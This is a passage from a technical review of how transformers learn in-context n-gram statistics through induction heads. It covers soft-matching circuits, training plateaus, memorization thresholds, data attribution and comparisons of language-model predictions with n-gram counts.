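Katz back-off uses the long window to estimate the probability of continuations that have followed it before, and a shorter window for those that haven't. It lowers the estimates for seen continuations to leave some probability for unseen ones. In Chen and Goodman's experiments on news text, Katz back-off and Jelinek–Mercer interpolation consistently did well, and pseudo-counts alone did poorly.

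### Giving partial matches some weight

The two-layer induction circuit can do something similar without any new parts. D'Angelo and colleagues analyze the design in which k first-layer heads copy the preceding tokens and one second-layer head compares windows, but they keep the match strength finite. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, every additional matching token multiplies a position's weight by $e^\kappa$. The circuit's prediction for symbol s is

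$$\hat P(s)=\frac{c/S+\sum_{i:\,x_i=s}e^{m_i}}{c+\sum_i e^{m_i}},\qquad m_i=\sum_{r=1}^{k}\kappa_r\,\mathbb{1}[x_{i-r}=x_{T-r+1}]$$

Here $m_i$ is the score of position $i$, $\kappa_r$ is the strength of a match $r$ places back, which may vary with $r$, and $S$ is the number of symbols. The constant $c$ comes from a special token at the start of the sequence and is zero if there is none.

Take k = 2, equal strengths and c = 0, with the following earlier positions:

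| Matching tokens | Positions | What followed | Weight of each, κ = 1 | Weight of each, κ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| both | 1 | A | 7.39 | 54.60 |
| one | 5 | B every time | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| none | 20 | A ten times, B ten times | 1 | 1 |

With κ = 2, the weights for A add up to 64.60 and those for B to 46.95, so A gets a probability of 0.58. With κ = 1, A gets 0.42, almost exactly its share of all 26 positions, because the five partial matches cancel the effect of the full one. As κ grows without limit, the probability of A approaches 1, the value obtained by counting only full matches.

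A short calculation turns this into a mixture like Jelinek and Mercer's. Write γ for $e^\kappa-1$. A full match then has the weight $(1+\gamma)^2=1+2\gamma+\gamma^2$. It therefore contributes 1 to a count that ignores the window, γ to each of two counts that require one matching token, and γ² to the exact count. A one-token match has the weight 1 + γ and contributes to the first count and one of the middle two. For κ = 2, the prediction of 0.58 breaks down as follows:

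| Tokens required to match | Observations | Estimate for A | Share of the mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 26 | 11/26 | 23% |
| one | 7 | 2/7 | 40% |
| two | 1 | 1 | 37% |

The middle row has seven observations because the full match is counted twice there, once for each token. If the full match had not occurred, the last row would disappear and the other two would rise to 44% and 56%. The circuit thus backs off to shorter matches without a separate rule.

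D'Angelo and colleagues stress that the shares depend on the sequence, whereas basic Jelinek–Mercer interpolation fixes λ in advance. The more refined versions that Chen and Goodman tested choose λ according to how often the longer context has occurred, but they still need separate text to set the values.

The circuit also counts matches on the older word alone, which classical methods ignore. When an n-gram model shortens its window, it always drops the oldest word first, so after "the cat" it would fall back on earlier cases of "cat". If the strengths $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are equal, the circuit gives "the dog" the same weight as "a cat". This seems a poor choice for ordinary text, but the model can correct it by using different strengths.

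The comparison with Katz back-off is looser. In the limit of very large κ, which D'Angelo and colleagues equate with Katz's rule, the head attends only to the best matches available. Once a full match exists, it therefore gives no weight to a continuation that has never followed the window, whereas Katz back-off reserves some probability for it.

### The first token as a source of pseudo-counts

Partial matches can't add weight to a symbol that has not yet occurred, because the circuit only redistributes weight among symbols already in the context. A beginning-of-sequence token, which many models place before every text, can add this weight. In the trained induction heads described earlier, such a token contributes almost nothing to the prediction, but here it carries a flat vector with the value 1/S for each of the S symbols. Any attention it receives therefore adds the same amount of weight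 to every symbol.

A flat vector also has the same dot product with every one-hot query, so the token's weight c does not depend on the current window. To add α pseudo-counts to each symbol, the construction sets

$$c=\alpha S\,e^{k\kappa}$$

which makes the token worth as much as αS full matches. As κ grows, partial matches fade and the prediction becomes

$$\hat P(s)=\frac{n_s+\alpha}{n+\alpha S}$$

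where n is the number of full matches and $n_s$ the number of them followed by s. With five symbols, α = 1 and a single full match followed by A, the circuit gives A a probability of 1/3 and each of the others 1/6. Without the token, A would get 1.

The construction identifies the token by its distance from the final position, so the weights as written work for only one sequence length. A head could presumably identify the token by its vector instead, since no other token has the same one.

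### What trained models do

D'Angelo and colleagues tested this on chains with k = 2 and five symbols, scoring only the prediction after the last symbol. They compared three two-layer models. The first was the construction, in which training could change at most the match strengths. The second had the same simplified attention-only architecture but learned all its weights. The third was a standard transformer with an MLP, layer normalization and a 64-dimensional residual stream.

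In one set of experiments, each of the 25 windows had its own independent row of probabilities, so a partial match gave no information about the current row. The best prediction in this case adds one to each exact count. The hand-built model with κ = 100 behaved like plain counting and did badly on short sequences, but it came close to the optimum with the beginning token. The trained model with that token also attended only to the token and the exact matches.

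Without the token, soft matching came close to the optimum too, which is odd at first sight, since the partial matches are uninformative here. They help because, averaged over many unrelated rows, what follows them is roughly uniform. They serve as a noisy substitute for pseudo-counts. The appropriate strength then depends on the length of the sequence, and the researchers derive an approximation for it:

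$$\kappa\approx\ln\!\left(1+\frac{S}{\left(1+\frac{\alpha S^{k+1}}{T-k-1}\right)^{1/k}-1}\right)$$

For this task, the derivation gives about 2.0 at 64 symbols and 4.4 at 1,024. A full match therefore outweighs a position with no match by a factor of 59 at 64 symbols and about 7,200 at 1,024, so the model should rely more on exact matches when there are more symbols. The derivation assumes that all windows are equally common and independent, which is a rough assumption for k above 1.

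The other experiments used a hierarchical design, where shorter windows are informative. The researchers first drew a base distribution, then a row for each single symbol, centered on the base, and finally a row for each pair, centered on the row of its more recent symbol. Two windows that end in the same symbol therefore tend to have similar continuations. All three kinds of model performed about equally well and clearly beat every fixed pseudo-count, although the hand-built model has only two adjustable numbers, $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$.

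That is good evidence that soft matching accounts for most of the trained models' gains. It is weaker evidence that the models are near the optimum, because the best possible prediction has no simple formula in this setting and the pseudo-count baselines can't use shorter windows.

The attention patterns agree with the predictions. The trained models had the copying heads described earlier and a second-layer head that put the most weight on full matches and a smaller but visible amount on partial ones, even when a beginning token was available. The researchers made some of this easier by fixing the beginning token's vector to the flat one and, in the model trained without that token, by starting the first layer from ready-made copying heads.

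The learned strength $\kappa_1$ was larger than $\kappa_2$. With illustrative values of 3 and 1, a match on the recent token alone would have a weight of 20, and a match on the older token alone a weight of 2.7. This ordering fits the task, in which only windows with the same recent symbol share a parent row. The packed encoding has the opposite ordering because it is least sensitive to the newest token, while a circuit with one slot per token allows each strength to be set separately. D'Angelo and colleagues don't prove that the learned ordering is optimal, and finding the best strengths remains an open problem for both kinds of task.

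### When the right window length varies

All of these chains had the same k, so training could settle on one set of strengths. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) mixes sequences from order-1 and order-3 chains without marking which is which. Counting with k = 3 is always valid, since an order-1 chain is a special case of an order-3 chain, but on order-1 sequences it spreads the observations over far more windows than necessary. With enough training, the transformer's predictions followed bigram counts on order-1 sequences and four-token counts on order-3 sequences. With a mixture of orders 1 and 2, the predictions also followed the counts for each sequence's order.

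The necessary context length can also change from one token to the next. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers' In-Context Learning of Variable-Order Markov Chains* (Zhou, Tian and Diggavi, 2024) gives an example with the symbols a, b and c. If the last symbol is b or c, it alone determines the probabilities for the next symbol, but if it is a, the symbol before it also matters. This chain needs five rows of probabilities, compared with nine in a full order-2 table. The model must infer from the sequence both the probabilities and which contexts need the extra symbol.

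The optimal method for such chains is context-tree weighting, an algorithm from data compression. Zhou and colleagues rewrite its prediction as

$$P(s)=\sum_{l=0}^{D}\omega_l\,P_l(s)$$

where D is the longest window allowed, $P_l$ is the estimate from the last l symbols with pseudo-counts added, and $\omega_l$ is the probability that l is the right length. This looks much like the soft-matching mixture, but the weights come from different evidence. Suppose "a" has been followed ten times by b and ten times by c. If every b came after "b a" and every c after "c a", the longer window is clearly worth using. If the two continuations are evenly mixed in both cases, it is better to pool them. The shares in soft matching are the same either way, because they depend on how many positions match and not on what followed them.

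An attention head also cannot easily provide the raw counts that $\omega_l$ requires. Its weights sum to one, so three cases out of four give the same result as 300 out of 400. The construction by Zhou and colleagues recovers the counts using additional statistics about which symbol came before. Suppose that at position 400, "a" makes up a quarter of the text, "c" preceded it in a fifth of those cases, and "b" followed "c a" half the time. Then "b" has followed "c a" 400 × ¼ × ⅕ × ½ = 10 times. Attention computes the fractions and the MLP multiplies them. The construction takes D + 2 layers: one to copy the window, one to collect the statistics, and D to work through the possible lengths.

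On chains with three symbols, D = 5 and 1,536 positions, the construction would need seven layers, but ordinary two-layer transformers, once trained, stayed fairly close to the optimal algorithm throughout the sequence. Adding layers helped slightly, with gains leveling off at about four layers. One-layer models did little better than predicting from overall symbol frequencies. Attention-only models did considerably worse than full ones, in contrast to the results for a fixed k.

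To find out how two layers could be enough, Zhou and colleagues built the copying and counting layers by hand and trained only the MLP and output layer after them. Removing information about counts made the predictions worse, but not by much. An ordinary two-layer transformer performed about as well as the versions that had the counts. This suggests that a single MLP can learn an approximate rule for weighting matches of different lengths, though it doesn't show that the trained model uses the same rule. The attention maps support the copying and counting steps, since some heads attend at short fixed distances and later heads attend to the places where the last few symbols had occurred before.

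The strengths $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ stay fixed once training ends, but a model can also infer from the context which distances matter. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) studies sequences in which each new symbol depends on just one of the last m symbols, chosen at random. The probability of choosing each distance varies between sequences, but all sequences share one table of bigram probabilities, which the weights can store. Suppose the table gives the observed symbol a probability of 0.6 after the symbol one back and 0.2 after the symbol two back. The first distance then gets 75% of the credit. In the paper's three-layer construction, the first layer assigns this credit at every position, the second averages it over the sequence, and the third uses the average to set its attention. Models trained from scratch had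 attention patterns and predictions similar to those of the construction.

### Similarity that token matching misses

Soft matching measures similarity by counting equal tokens, and D'Angelo and colleagues prove that their tasks favor this comparison. Renaming the symbols leaves the distribution of sequences unchanged, and if the initial weights have the same symmetry, idealized training preserves it. The matching head can then only test whether two tokens are equal. Natural language has no such symmetry, so a head in a language model might also treat "cat" and "dog" as a partial match. Their theory covers only the two-layer attention-only architecture, and they leave larger models and natural text to future work.

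*Learning Source Structure* describes a task in which looking for equal tokens is the wrong approach. Each of 16 symbols stands for a pair of hidden values, and the two values follow separate order-1 Markov chains. Different symbols can share a value, so what followed one symbol helps predict what will follow another, but the assignment of pairs to symbols changes with every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, two-layer transformers had an excess loss of 0.143 and 0.134 bits per prediction in two runs, relative to a predictor that knows the true probabilities. An optimal method that ignores the hidden pairs has an excess loss of 0.124 bits, so these models gained nothing from the structure. Eight-layer models trained on four times as many sequences reduced the excess loss to 0.040 bits, close to the optimum of 0.038.

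## How in-context matching forms during training

Gradient descent does not easily produce an induction head, because it changes a model's weights in small steps and the head's two layers are nearly useless without each other.

Edelman and colleagues followed the process in two-layer attention-only transformers trained on order-1 Markov chains with two or three symbols. Throughout training, they compared the model's predictions with three fixed strategies. Take the context

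*b a b b a b a*

The strategies give these probabilities for "b" as the next symbol:

| Strategy | Probability of "b" | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform guess | 1/2 | there are two symbols |
| Single-token counts (k = 0) | 4/7 | four of the seven symbols are "b" |
| In-context bigrams (k = 1) | 1 | "b" followed both earlier cases of "a" |

The predictions were uniform at first. The loss then fell quickly to the level of predicting from single-token counts, stayed almost flat for a long time, and dropped sharply again to near the optimum. During this second drop, the predictions switched to in-context bigrams and the attention patterns of an induction head appeared. The loss of one-layer models never dropped a second time. With k = 2 and three heads per layer, training went through four stages: uniform predictions, then predictions using windows of zero, one and two tokens.

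### Why each layer depends on the other

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) reduces the second drop to the growth of two numbers, δ and β. δ is how strongly layer 1 favors the preceding position, and β is how strongly layer 2 favors positions whose record from layer 1 matches the current token. Both are close to zero at the start of training and large in a finished induction head.

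If β is zero, layer 2 ignores the records, so improving them doesn't change where it attends. If δ is zero, each record is just an average of all the tokens so far, and matching against it barely helps. To a first approximation, the loss near the start is therefore

$$L\approx L_0-q\,\beta\,\delta$$

where $L_0$ is the loss of single-token counts and q is a positive constant. The push on β is qδ and the push on δ is qβ, so neither number moves while both are zero. The formula doesn't favor positive values either, since two negative ones lower the loss just as much.

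Two small statistical effects break the tie. The first acts on β. An untrained first layer gives position j the average of the first j tokens. If "a" came just before position j, this average contains about 1/j more "a" than usual, so matching the current "a" against the averages already slightly favors the positions that follow an "a". The second effect acts on δ. In a random chain with ten symbols, the average probability of returning to a symbol after two steps is about 10.8%, slightly above the 10% expected by chance. The symbol before the current one therefore weakly predicts the next one, which draws the first layer's attention to it.

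For sequences of N symbols, the resulting growth rates are

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx\frac{I\,H_N}{3N},\qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt}\approx\frac{F}{3N}$$

where $H_N=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N$ is roughly log N, and I and F are positive constants that depend on the random tables. Both numbers grow steadily while the loss hardly changes. Once they are around 1, the softmax sharpens the attention quickly and the loss drops. A sudden improvement can therefore come at the end of slow, regular growth in the weights.

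Gibson and colleagues tested this account by redrawing the second-to-last symbol of every sequence at random, which removes the direct push on δ. As predicted, β still grew in proportion to time, but δ grew with the square of time because only the growing β now pushed it. The equations approximate the training of a very small attention-only model with relative positional encodings under plain gradient descent. They do not capture the effects of more elaborate optimizers.

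Edelman and colleagues prove a similar order of events for sequences of two symbols and a model without a softmax. After one step of gradient descent, layer 2's scores for equal tokens have grown about four times as much as its scores for different tokens. Layer 1 still favors the current position, and the previous position becomes dominant only after the second step. The evidence that layer 2 develops first is less clear in their full transformers.

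This simplified model predicts from single-token counts if layer 1 favors the current position and layer 2 treats all tokens alike. The early gradient pushes layer 1 toward that solution, which may delay the better bigram solution. Edelman and colleagues also trained transformers on chains where single-token counts predicted no better than uniform guessing. Those models had no long plateau and learned bigrams much faster, even when tested on the original chains. The altered chains may differ in other ways that help learning, so this result doesn't settle whether the single-token solution causes the delay.

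### Plateaus at every shorter window

With longer windows, training can stall more than once. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) explain why in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*. Suppose the next symbol depends on the last two, and the model has learned to predict as well as possible from the last one alone. The true probability of "c" is 0.9 after "b a" and 0.1 after "d a", and the two pairs are equally common. The model predicts 0.5 in both cases, so its errors are −0.4 and +0.4. A small change that shifts both predictions equally improves one as much as it worsens the other, so only a change that distinguishes "b a" from "d a" would help.

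In general, the derivative of the loss with respect to a weight θ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}=\mathbb{E}\,\Big\langle\,p_\theta-p,\ \frac{\partial\log p_\theta}{\partial\theta}\Big\rangle$$

where p contains the true probabilities and $p_\theta$ the model's. If the second factor depends only on a shorter window, averaging over the older tokens replaces p with the best prediction from that window. A model that already makes this prediction has a derivative of zero.

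Varre and colleagues construct such a model by taking the circuit with one first-layer head per distance and switching off the heads for the older tokens. An inactive head writes nothing to its slot, and layer 2 doesn't read that slot. Changing only what the head writes, or only whether layer 2 reads the slot, has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero for both.

For a window of m tokens, with m < k, they prove that the size of the gradient is at most of the order of

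$$\sqrt c\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p_m-\hat P_m\rVert^2+T\sqrt c\,e^{-c}$$

where $p_m$ is the true probability given m tokens, $\hat P_m$ is the in-context estimate, T is the sequence length and c is the scale of the attention weights. The first term comes from errors in the counts, and the second from attention that leaks to positions that don't match. Both vanish if T grows without limit and c grows in proportion to it. (The paper gives an exponential rate for the first term, but the squared error of a frequency shrinks only like 1/T. The conclusion still holds.) The small pushes in the analysis by Gibson and colleagues are compatible with this theorem, since they also vanish for very long sequences.

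A near-zero gradient explains why training slows down, but not how long the plateau lasts or how it ends. Varre and colleagues suggest that the curvature of the loss or the randomness of the training examples eventually moves the model off the plateau. The theory also doesn't determine which distance the model learns to use first, since under some assumptions a predictor that uses only the token two places back also has a near-zero gradient.

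In their experiment with k = 2, five symbols and sequences of 32, both first-layer heads began by attending evenly to all the tokens so far. Both then shifted their attention to the previous token, and the loss reached another plateau. The loss left this plateau when one head shifted its attention to the token two places back.

### How gradient descent finds the right position

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, study sequences in which each symbol depends on at most one earlier position, its parent, which need not be the position immediately before it. The parent positions are the same in every sequence, but the probabilities of each symbol given its parent change. The model therefore has to store the parent positions in its weights and estimate the probabilities from the context.

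"How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent" proves that gradient descent raises the first-layer attention score for a symbol's parent, the earlier symbol it depends on, faster than the score for any other position. The gradient on the parent's score is proportional to the mutual information between the two symbols, which measures how much knowing one helps predict the other. Information about a symbol can only be lost along a chain of dependencies, so the gradient is smaller for every other position.

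For Markov chains with two symbols, the calculation is short. Let λ = P(a|a) + P(b|b) − 1, which is positive if symbols tend to repeat and negative if they tend to alternate. The push toward the position d places back then depends on the average of $\lambda^{d+1}$ over the random tables. If all tables are equally likely, the averages are:

| Places back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
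| Average of $\lambda^{d+1}$ | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/15 |

Training pushes attention most strongly toward the previous position. It also pushes attention toward the position three places back, although that symbol adds no information once the previous one is known. Odd powers of λ cancel between repeating and alternating chains, while even powers do not. Edelman and colleagues saw this pattern in trained transformers, where layer 1 began to favor odd distances shortly before the induction head formed.

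The proof by Nichani and colleagues avoids the mutual dependence between the layers by starting layer 2 with a small preference for matching tokens, which gives layer 1 a signal from the first step. It then trains the two layers one after the other, as does the later proof from *What One Cannot, Two Can*. After training, the first layer puts all but about 1/T of its attention on the parent. For Markov chains, the two proofs give loss bounds of the same form. The learned circuit also works on transition tables unlike those in training, as long as every transition has some minimum probability.

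In an order-k chain, each symbol has k parents. Nichani and colleagues give a construction for this case, and in their experiments each first-layer head learned to attend to a different parent. They do not prove that training finds this solution. Such a proof would have to show how heads that start out alike come to attend to different positions.

### Time to emergence

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) train both layers together from zero on a different task. The context lists N items, each followed by its label, then repeats one of the items, and the model has to return that item's label. Items and labels are random vectors of length D, and the model has 28D² weights, or 114,688 for D = 64.

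Muşat and colleagues prove that 19 numbers describe all these weights throughout training. Rotating all the item vectors together leaves the task unchanged. Because of this symmetry, training can't favor any direction, so most weights must stay at zero or equal one another.

In their experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large, and these three form an induction head. When the researchers held the other 16 at zero, training took nearly the same course, only slightly faster. That three numbers are enough is therefore an experimental finding. A second theorem takes it as an assumption and proves that the three always emerge in this order:

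| What emerges | Time | Source of the early signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output of what layer 2 retrieves | proportional to N | even an average over the whole context contains a little of the right label |
| Matching in layer 2 | proportional to N² | the right label gets about 1/N of the attention, and its record contains about 1/N of its item |
| Attention from label to item in layer 1 | proportional to N², after matching | the other two parts are already in place |

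For long contexts, doubling the number of pairs thus makes the induction head take about four times as long to form. The equations by Gibson and colleagues give a much shorter time for Markov chains, proportional to N/log N if training scores only the final prediction. Lengthening the sequence from 256 to 512 symbols then makes the head take about 1.8 times as long to form. The times differ because a list of items and labels has only one matching position, whose signal is the product of two factors of about 1/N, while in a chain with ten distinct symbols, the number of matching positions grows with the sequence and their signals add up.

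These theorems all leave out MLPs and layer normalization. Their other main simplifications are as follows:

| Work | Proved result | Simplifications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edelman and colleagues | two steps reach the bigram solution | no softmax, two symbols, specially chosen chains for the second step |
| Varre and colleagues | shorter windows are near-stationary | layer 1 attends by position only, unlimited sequence length and weight size |
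| Nichani and colleagues | layer 1 finds the parent | most weights fixed, layers trained in turn, at most one parent per symbol |
| Muşat and colleagues | 19 numbers describe training | zero initial weights, perfectly symmetric data, exact average gradients |
| Muşat and colleagues | time grows with N² | only three numbers can change, all inputs at right angles, question always about the last pair |

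### Memorizing chains instead of matching

If training uses a fixed set of K tables instead of a new one for every sequence, a model can store them all, work out from the context which one produced the sequence, and predict from that table. This strategy needs less context than counting, but it fails on chains whose tables were not used in training.

Gibson and colleagues trained two-block transformers with MLPs on chains with ten symbols. The outcome depended on K:

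| Number of training chains | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Below about 94 | the model memorizes and forms no induction head |
| About 94 to 7,000 | an induction head forms, but memorization later replaces it |
| Above about 7,000 | the induction head remains |

A memorizing model uses a different circuit. Its first block encodes each pair of neighboring symbols, and the second attention layer averages these codes over the whole sequence. The second MLP combines the average with the current symbol to produce the stored probabilities. Gibson and colleagues confirmed this with activation patching. When they replaced the average in a sequence from chain A with the average from a chain B sequence, the model predicted using B's stored probabilities.

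The lower threshold results from competition between the induction circuit and memorization. An induction head takes about the same time to form whatever the number of chains, K, while memorization takes longer as K grows. The circuit that develops faster contributes more to the predictions and so receives more of the gradient. Of 64 runs at K = 94 with different random seeds, some formed an induction head early, and the others still had none after 50,000 steps. Slowing the induction circuit's learning roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the second MLP the identity of the chain, which speeds up memorization, raised the threshold tenfold.

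The upper threshold seems to reflect how many tables the model can store and retrieve. Its value is less certain because the researchers extrapolated it from how long the induction head lasted at smaller K. Extrapolating from the share of chains the model memorized gives about 5,000. In a reduced version of the memorizing circuit, removing one hidden layer from the second MLP lowered the threshold by a factor of ten. This circuit can also handle new chains if its average can hold all 100 transition probabilities, so success on new chains doesn't prove that the model has an induction head.

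*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (Lepage, Mary and Picard, 2025) found a similar switch with 30 symbols and between 1 and 10,000 training chains. With many chains, models with a hidden size of 32 or less learned neither strategy well, while larger ones formed induction heads. Even a single chain was enough for induction heads to form if the researchers randomly relabeled its symbols for every sequence. Thirty symbols can be relabeled in about 2.7 × 10³² ways, far too many to memorize.

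Lepage and colleagues also tried giving the symbols new random vectors in every sequence. Induction heads formed only after the researchers added empty dimensions to the vectors and enlarged the network. They suspect that the first layer's copy had been mixing with the information that identified each token, which would fit the need for separate subspaces in the residual stream.

### Repetition and timing in language-model training

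For pretraining on ordinary text, the evidence comes from experiments and fitted formulas. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of up to 350 million parameters and added existing models of up to 7 billion. If each update uses B sequences of C tokens, induction heads start to form after about

$$574{,}000\times B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

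training tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, that is 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986, and model size made no significant difference.

According to this formula, doubling the context length reduces the number of updates by 35%, although the model processes 30% more tokens in total. Muşat and colleagues found that longer contexts only slowed learning. Aoyama and colleagues point out that a longer context makes the right position harder to find, but in natural text it also provides more tokens per update and more repeated word pairs. These benefits appear to outweigh the added difficulty in their experiments. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads formed.

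To study repetition separately, they generated text from the bigram statistics of a web corpus and controlled two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token A, which B had followed. Reliability is the probability that B follows again. In 60 models with different combinations, the boundary for forming induction heads was roughly

$$\text{reliability}=0.156\times\text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

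At a frequency of 10%, this requires a reliability of about 37%, and at 1%, about 89%. The number of repeated pairs is not enough to predict whether induction heads form. A frequency of 10% with a reliability of 90% produces as many repeated pairs as a frequency of 90% with a reliability of 10%, but only the first combination led to induction heads.

Repetition was not sufficient in fully artificial text where the underlying probability of each token didn't depend on the previous token. No head trained on this text reached a clear matching score, even with both quantities at 90%, although some other measures showed partial induction. Word categories and a few very common words, both typical of natural language, helped only near the boundary.

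The timing also varies between larger models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that the induction circuit reached its final size after 20 to 23 billion tokens in two models trained on the DCLM web corpus, and after about 6 billion in models trained on the Pile, another text collection. The models also differ in design, so the training data alone may not explain the gap. Unlike these figures, the formula by Aoyama and colleagues predicts when the circuit starts to grow.

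Heads also learn to send spare attention to the first token of a text, but this happened much later in the DCLM models. It was half complete after 264 billion tokens in one and 419 billion in the other. The change was sharp in the first model and gradual in the second, so attention patterns don't always form abruptly.

### Which training examples matter

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters back to individual training examples. They estimated how much giving each example slightly more weight in training would change a head's matching behavior. The most influential examples were highly repetitive: XML, LaTeX, program code, database rows and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". The top 10% of examples accounted for up to half of the total influence.

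The researchers then retrained the models over the period when the heads form. Removing the influential examples, at most 10% of the data, delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating those examples made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating random examples had little effect. But the models eventually reached similar matching scores in all cases, so the influential examples mainly affected how soon the heads formed.

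The influential examples were spread evenly through training, although the heads appeared suddenly. When Chen and colleagues moved examples from well before or after the transition into it, those examples worked just as well. The smallest model's matching score still rose when they excluded a random 95% of the examples in this period from the weight updates. They conclude that the heads build up steadily and that repetitive examples speed this up. This fits the theory by Gibson and colleagues, in which weights grow steadily until the softmax produces a sudden change. But that theory covers only Markov chains, and nobody has shown that its equations also describe language models.

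Artificial examples based on the influential ones also raised matching scores. Patterns found with the 14-million-parameter model raised scores by 10 to 16% in all four model sizes. In the largest model, the increase was 9.8%, compared with 2.6% for patterns found with that model itself.

These experiments also bear on whether induction heads cause in-context learning. Barez and colleagues note that removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that point, not that its formation gave rise to the ability. Chen and colleagues sped up or held back the formation of the heads, and the models' benefit from a long context rose or fell accordingly. This is stronger evidence than the earlier coincidence in timing, but repetitive text could also improve the use of context through other parts of the model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such hidden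 causes.

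## How much n-gram rules and induction heads explain in trained language models

Ordinary text, unlike random Markov chains, has no formula for the best possible prediction. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) instead took each of a trained model's predictions and searched for an n-gram rule that came close to it.

### Choosing a rule after the fact

Each rule keeps, drops or replaces with a wildcard every one of the last few tokens, and then counts what followed the resulting pattern in the training data. For the context "the tired dog", some of the rules are:

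| Rule | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| Keep all three tokens | continuations of "the tired dog" |
| Drop "tired" | continuations of "the dog" |
| Wildcard for "tired" | continuations of "the", any token, "dog" |
| Keep only the last token | continuations of "dog" |

With up to seven tokens, there are several hundred rules. For every context, Nguyen picks the rule whose probabilities q are closest to the model's own probabilities p, measured by

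$$d(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_t|p(t)-q(t)|$$

which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no overlap. On TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories that GPT-4 generated, the best rule and the model had the same top prediction 79% of the time. On Wikipedia, the figure was 68%.

Because the method uses the model's output to choose a rule, it cannot predict that output without first running the model. With hundreds of candidate rules, one will often be close whatever the model computes. Agreement between a rule and the model is also uninformative when every sensible method gives the same answer, such as "time" after "once upon a". Nguyen therefore calls the rules a description of the predictions, not an explanation.

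Nguyen trained five models on the same stories in different orders. Where the five agreed, a rule usually came close to their predictions, even for contexts rare in the training data. The selected rules also became better at predicting the actual next token as training went on. The set of rules never changed, so the model's predictions must have moved toward better rules. Part of what the model learned is therefore equivalent to choosing the right rule, and the rules themselves don't describe that choice.

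### Where a trained model keeps its bigrams

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked inside trained models for the simplest of these rules, the bigram. They froze the weights of Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to a billion parameters, then trained a mask to set as many weights as possible to zero while the remaining ones reproduce bigram probabilities. The mask leaves the embedding and unembedding matrices intact.

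The subnetworks' log probabilities correlated with those of true bigrams at more than 0.95. The fit stopped improving at about 10 million remaining parameters, regardless of model size. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the non-embedding parameters, or fewer than two million, reached a correlation of 0.96.

The first MLP holds more of the bigram subnetwork than any other layer. The first block also rotates the residual stream away from the current token's embedding and toward the form the last layer uses to predict the next token. In GPT-2 large, this block reduces the typical angle to that final form from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees, and the subnetwork alone produces a similar rotation.

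Chang and Bergen found subnetworks that imitate bigrams even in models with random weights, although the fit was worse, so finding one in a trained model is limited evidence that the model uses it. Removing the subnetwork is a better test. When they did this, the model produced incoherent text that repeated a single frequent token, while removing the same number of random parameters from the same layers had almost no effect. So the model needs these parameters, but perhaps not only for bigrams. In Pythia 1B, the best 500,000 parameters reproduced bigrams with a correlation of 0.949 early in training and 0.919 at the end. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model may come to reuse some of these parameters for subtler predictions.

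### Longer n-grams as pretraining proceeds

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared the predictions of 1,418 model checkpoints with n-gram probabilities from each model's training data. Early in training, the predictions correlated most strongly with word frequency. The correlation with bigrams peaked later, then the correlation with trigrams, and so on up to n = 5. As the predictions became more correlated with longer n-grams, they became less correlated with shorter ones, and this shift was greater in larger models. The order resembles the stages that Edelman and colleagues saw on Markov chains, although the models in that study counted n-grams within the context instead of learning them from the training data.

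The same phases appeared in Mamba, a state-space model, and RWKV, a recurrent network, which both lack a transformer's attention heads. When Michaelov and colleagues trained all three architectures on the same text, the models' predictions had correlations of at least 0.93 from the 80th update on. The phases therefore probably depend more on the text and the training objective than on any particular circuit.

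Word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variance in log probabilities, depending on the model. This result has the same weakness as Nguyen's, because a model's probabilities can track n-gram counts even if the model doesn't compute them from those counts.

Fully trained models also differ a great deal from the shortest n-grams. The complete Pythia 1B correlates with bigrams at 0.63, while its best subnetwork correlates at 0.99. The difference also shows up in research on human reading, where Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, found that the models closest to n-grams best predicted how long people look at each word.

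### How much context the predictions need

Researchers can delete distant text and see what changes, instead of comparing predictions with counts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut ordinary prompts down to their last five or ten tokens and compared the final token's residual stream with its residual stream in the full prompt. They subtracted the average stream, because all tokens share a large common component, and then measured cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction.

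The similarity was high in the early blocks and fell gradually until about the eleventh. Even after the first block, keeping five tokens preserved much more of the stream than keeping only the current one. Early blocks therefore do collect nearby tokens, and the high similarity there isn't merely a result of the stream still consisting mostly of the current token's embedding. Some distant information also arrives in these blocks, since the similarity was below 1 from the start. The team calls this pattern a soft specialization. Truncation affected longer words and word fragments least and punctuation most, perhaps because a comma or full stop can hold a summary of the preceding clause.

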